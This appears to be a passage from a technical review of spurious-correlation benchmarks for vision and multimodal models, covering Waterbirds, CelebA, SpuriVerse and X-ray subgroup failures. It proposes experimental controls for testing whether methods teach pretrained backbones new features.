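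| Backbone | Ordinary training | Reweighted training | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly represents birds | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Represents birds, but the background is more salient | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Birds are more salient than backgrounds | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

In the first row, reweighting only stops the network from following the background, so it guesses. Yet K is higher there than in the second row, where the network does classify the bird. With the strongest backbone, K is close to zero even though the dataset is the same.

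### Two different questions about Waterbirds

Bell and colleagues' measures put Waterbirds among the most valid benchmarks, while Izmailov and colleagues say it should not be a primary measure of feature learning. Both can be right because they test different things. Bell and colleagues keep the backbone fixed and test whether the benchmark ranks correction methods consistently. Izmailov and colleagues examine how much the backbone learned from the skewed pictures, which for Waterbirds is often very little.

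Their results also suggest that the ranking mostly reflects how well each method weights features that the backbone already had. The best method in Bell and colleagues' own runs scored 87.0%, slightly less than the 88.2% that Izmailov and colleagues got by fitting only a last layer to balanced pictures. (The procedures differ, so the small gap itself means little.)

The ranking may also not hold for other pretrained networks. Benoit and colleagues found that changing the network could reverse the order of DivDis and D-BAT. The leading methods in the audit are also close together on Waterbirds, with reweighting at 86.7%, resampling at 85.6% and group DRO at 84.8%.

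### When ordinary training stops failing

A dataset can meet the first requirement with one model and fail it with another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) left out CelebA because CLIP's accuracy did not fall on the group where accuracy usually falls. But CLIP relied on other shortcuts. Its accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

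*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) argues that CelebA and Waterbirds are too easy for multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures without training on the task. One such model, Qwen2-VL, recognised 96.6% of CelebA's blond men as blond. But its worst-group accuracy, by the usual definition, was only 74.8%, for women who weren't blond. Some of its errors on these women may come from ambiguous labels.

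Hosseini and colleagues' results on Waterbirds don't support the claim. With a definition of "waterbird" in the prompt, a Qwen model correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but 64.0% of those on water. LLaVA recognised 59.3% of waterbirds on water but 13.2% of those on land. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle because the pictures are artificial, but that can't easily explain the gaps between groups, since the pictures with matching backgrounds are just as artificial.

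They also tested natural photographs, ranking those of each object by how clearly they show a possible cue. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from 2026, recognised everyday objects in 96.9% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 86.4% of those without it. They chose the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the average gap somewhat, but the problem remains. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that newer models can be more susceptible to such cues than older ones with lower general scores.

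Some older benchmarks still distinguish between current models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models zero-shot. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA mostly rose with ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.68). The correlation was only 0.27 on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars group.

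Sarridis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the second spurious feature, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. The UrbanCars class names were odd phrases such as "a photo of a truck car", and a model that confuses types of car will have low worst-group accuracy even if it ignores the surroundings.

### Splitting a test set by what pretraining covered

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied *domain generalisation*, in which a model trains on several kinds of picture, such as photographs and paintings, and then must classify another kind, such as sketches. They kept existing test sets but sorted the images by how well a pretrained backbone already handled them.

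Before fine-tuning a CLIP model, researchers calculated an alignment score for each test image, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the correct class name. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the class name was often written in the picture. They then split the remaining images at 0.21, roughly where accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise steeply.

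The table gives average accuracy (%) over five datasets. CLIPood and MIRO + MPA are fine-tuning methods designed to preserve what CLIP has already learned. The last row shows a reference model that was also trained on the kind of picture used in the test.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
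| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |

On well-aligned images, CLIPood is 13.6 points better than ordinary fine-tuning but only 5.7 points better than CLIP with no fine-tuning. Much of its apparent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from avoiding the damage that method does.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise, but their results support only a weaker claim. On poorly aligned images, the best method gained 9.1 points over zero-shot CLIP, about a third of the gap to the reference model. On well-aligned images, the best method closed nearly half of the gap. Results varied a lot between datasets. On poorly aligned household objects, CLIPood slightly outperformed the reference model (63.9% versus 61.9%), while on poorly aligned wildlife photographs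 the best method scored 24.9% and the reference model 83.2%.

Poorly aligned images also seem to be harder in general. The objects in them tend to be smaller, and even the reference model did 15 points worse on them. The score also measures only how well an image matches its correct label. Predicting whether a network trained on ambiguous data will rely on a bird or its background would require a similar score for the background.

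### Benchmarks built from a model's mistakes

One can also start with errors and look for the cues behind them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark called SpuriVerse this way:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human annotators kept 194 of them. For example, a model might say that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun.
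3. For each question, an image generator produced 10 pictures with the cue and 10 without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. The researchers kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher without the cue. This left 124 questions.

All 15 models tested did worse on the original 124 pictures than the 40.7% expected from guessing, with the best scoring 37.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

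Scores below chance are less surprising given that every question had already misled GPT-4o, and other models are probably prone to the same wrong answers. CounterAnimal exaggerated CLIP's weakness for a similar reason. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and o3 answered 50.0% of those with the cue correctly. But their filter still lets some questions through by luck. A model that gets half the pictures right regardless of the cue will show a 30-point difference in the expected direction about 13% of the time, and each question had three chances to pass, one per model.

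After fine-tuning on generated pictures for some of the cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original pictures with other cues, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models can learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid whichever answer looks most obvious, which would help on SpuriVerse and hurt elsewhere. Testing the fine-tuned model on the generated pictures without the cue would help distinguish these explanations, because the obvious answer should usually be right there.

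### Failures hidden in an average

An overall score can also hide a shortcut on a test set that seems to have none. On many benchmarks, models that do better on ordinary test data also do better on data from a new source, which suggests that they haven't learned a harmful shortcut. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models that do better on ordinary test data can do worse on most of the examples from the new source.

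They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples from the new source each model classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of those examples on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

In one task, models were trained on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested on detecting any abnormality in X-rays from another. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the training systems and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%) of them.

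A hypothetical pair of models shows how this can happen. Model B has higher ordinary accuracy than model A. On the 77% subset, A gets 70% right and B gets 68%. On the remaining images, A gets 60% and B gets 90%. Overall, B scores 73% and A scores 68%, so B seems to generalise better even though it is worse on most of the images.

Searching for a negative correlation makes it easier to find one, but Salaudeen and colleagues had good controls. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero among the most frequently misclassified images, so the chosen subsets weren't simply the hardest images. The negative correlation also held, though more weakly, when they used different architecture families for the search and the check. The subset was much smaller in some datasets, and contained only 6% of the images in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

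A negative correlation doesn't identify the shortcut or prove that there is one. Zero-shot vision-language models showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the same subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because those models hadn't trained on the source datasets and might have different weaknesses. Testing on a subset that reveals one kind of model's shortcuts may not reveal the shortcuts of another kind.

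### Are the older benchmarks obsolete?

The case for retiring the older benchmarks is that their scores now depend too much on pretraining. If a network could already recognise birds, its score can't show that a method taught it to. On CelebA, a better general model usually has a better worst-group score, so the benchmark adds little to an ordinary accuracy test. The small networks that always relied on the digit in Dominoes are also a poor guide to systems that could recognise vehicles before they saw the task. But pretraining hasn't solved the older benchmarks, as Zaazou and Thomas found with CLIP on Waterbirds.

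The benchmarks' artificiality is arguably useful because it gives experimenters control. With pasted birds, they can set the correlation between bird and background to exactly 100%, remove the background, or change the pretraining while keeping every training picture the same. None of this is possible with the billions of web pictures used to train a current model. Such experiments can establish that salience affects which of two features a model uses, even if they can't show how often deployed models use the wrong one. Their main weakness is that they label only two features. In the ModelDiff experiments of Shah and colleagues, pretraining made networks respond to human faces, which the labels for the four Waterbirds groups don't cover.

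The argument for new benchmarks is that people ask current models about all kinds of pictures, usually without training them on the task, and nobody has a list of the relevant cues. SpuriVerse and the hidden X-ray subset both contain failures that the standard groups would miss. However, a benchmark built from one model's errors makes that model look worse than others and becomes dated as models improve. SpuriVerse also mainly tests shortcuts that a model already has, so it can't replace an experiment on how a model learns from ambiguous labels.

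On balance, the older datasets are still worth using for controlled experiments, but a worst-group score is no longer enough without several controls.

### Controls for a pretrained model

The first is a baseline that keeps the pretrained backbone frozen. For CLIP this can be the zero-shot score, and for any backbone it can be the score of a last layer fitted to balanced data. If a new method does no better than that last layer, its score is no evidence that the backbone learned anything from it.

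Another baseline should measure how accurate a model can be using only the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but gave it only the second sentence. The model scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the paper argues that 61.6% is the right baseline for this task. The equivalent for Waterbirds is a classifier given only the backgrounds. A score below such a baseline isn't evidence that a model has learned the task, though it doesn't prove that the model used the cue.

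Researchers should also measure how salient both features are in the backbone before training. Description length measures salience better than ordinary probe accuracy does. Researchers could then report, for example, that the bird takes twice as many bits as the background in one backbone and half as many in another.

Once experimenters have measured both features, they can try to match them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call its availability. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square each matched the label 90% of the time. When they enlarged one shape to make its colour more available, a ResNet-18 relied more on that colour. When the circle was much larger, the network preferred its colour even if that colour predicted the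 label less reliably.

They also subtracted the best possible classifier's reliance on the spurious feature from the network's, because some reliance is reasonable if the feature adds information about the label. With a pretrained backbone, one could enlarge the bird or fade the background until both have the same description length. The diagonal network predicts an even split between equally salient features. If a real network still consistently preferred one, something other than measured salience would have to explain it.

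An easier control is to swap the roles of the features, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their reversed bird task. When the features are perfectly correlated in the training data, a method that uses only the training labels and unlabelled pictures will produce the same network in both versions of the task, apart from random variation. Its accuracies on mismatched pictures in the two versions must therefore add up to 100%. The table gives hypothetical examples of these accuracies.

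| Method | Bird is core | Background is core | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Method A, no further labels | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Method B, with a few labelled mismatched pictures | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |

If researchers reported only the first column, method A would look like a big improvement, but it only shifts the network's preference towards birds. That shift may be useful, but it would hurt performance on tasks where the background matters. Method B can adopt either rule, depending on what the extra labels indicate. For a method that produces two classifiers, as in HappyFaces, the equivalent of reporting both columns is to score both classifiers.

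Choosing a method's settings can also accidentally give it information about the intended feature. Bell and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is common practice. When those data include labelled mismatched pictures, even a method that never trains on them benefits from them. A fair test of learning from fully ambiguous labels would require choosing the settings without such pictures.

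The experiment needs at least two backbones, including one whose pretraining didn't cover the core feature, to distinguish methods that learn features from those that only select existing ones. Camera-trap photographs or medical images are probably better for this test than common birds, since pretraining is less likely to have covered their features.
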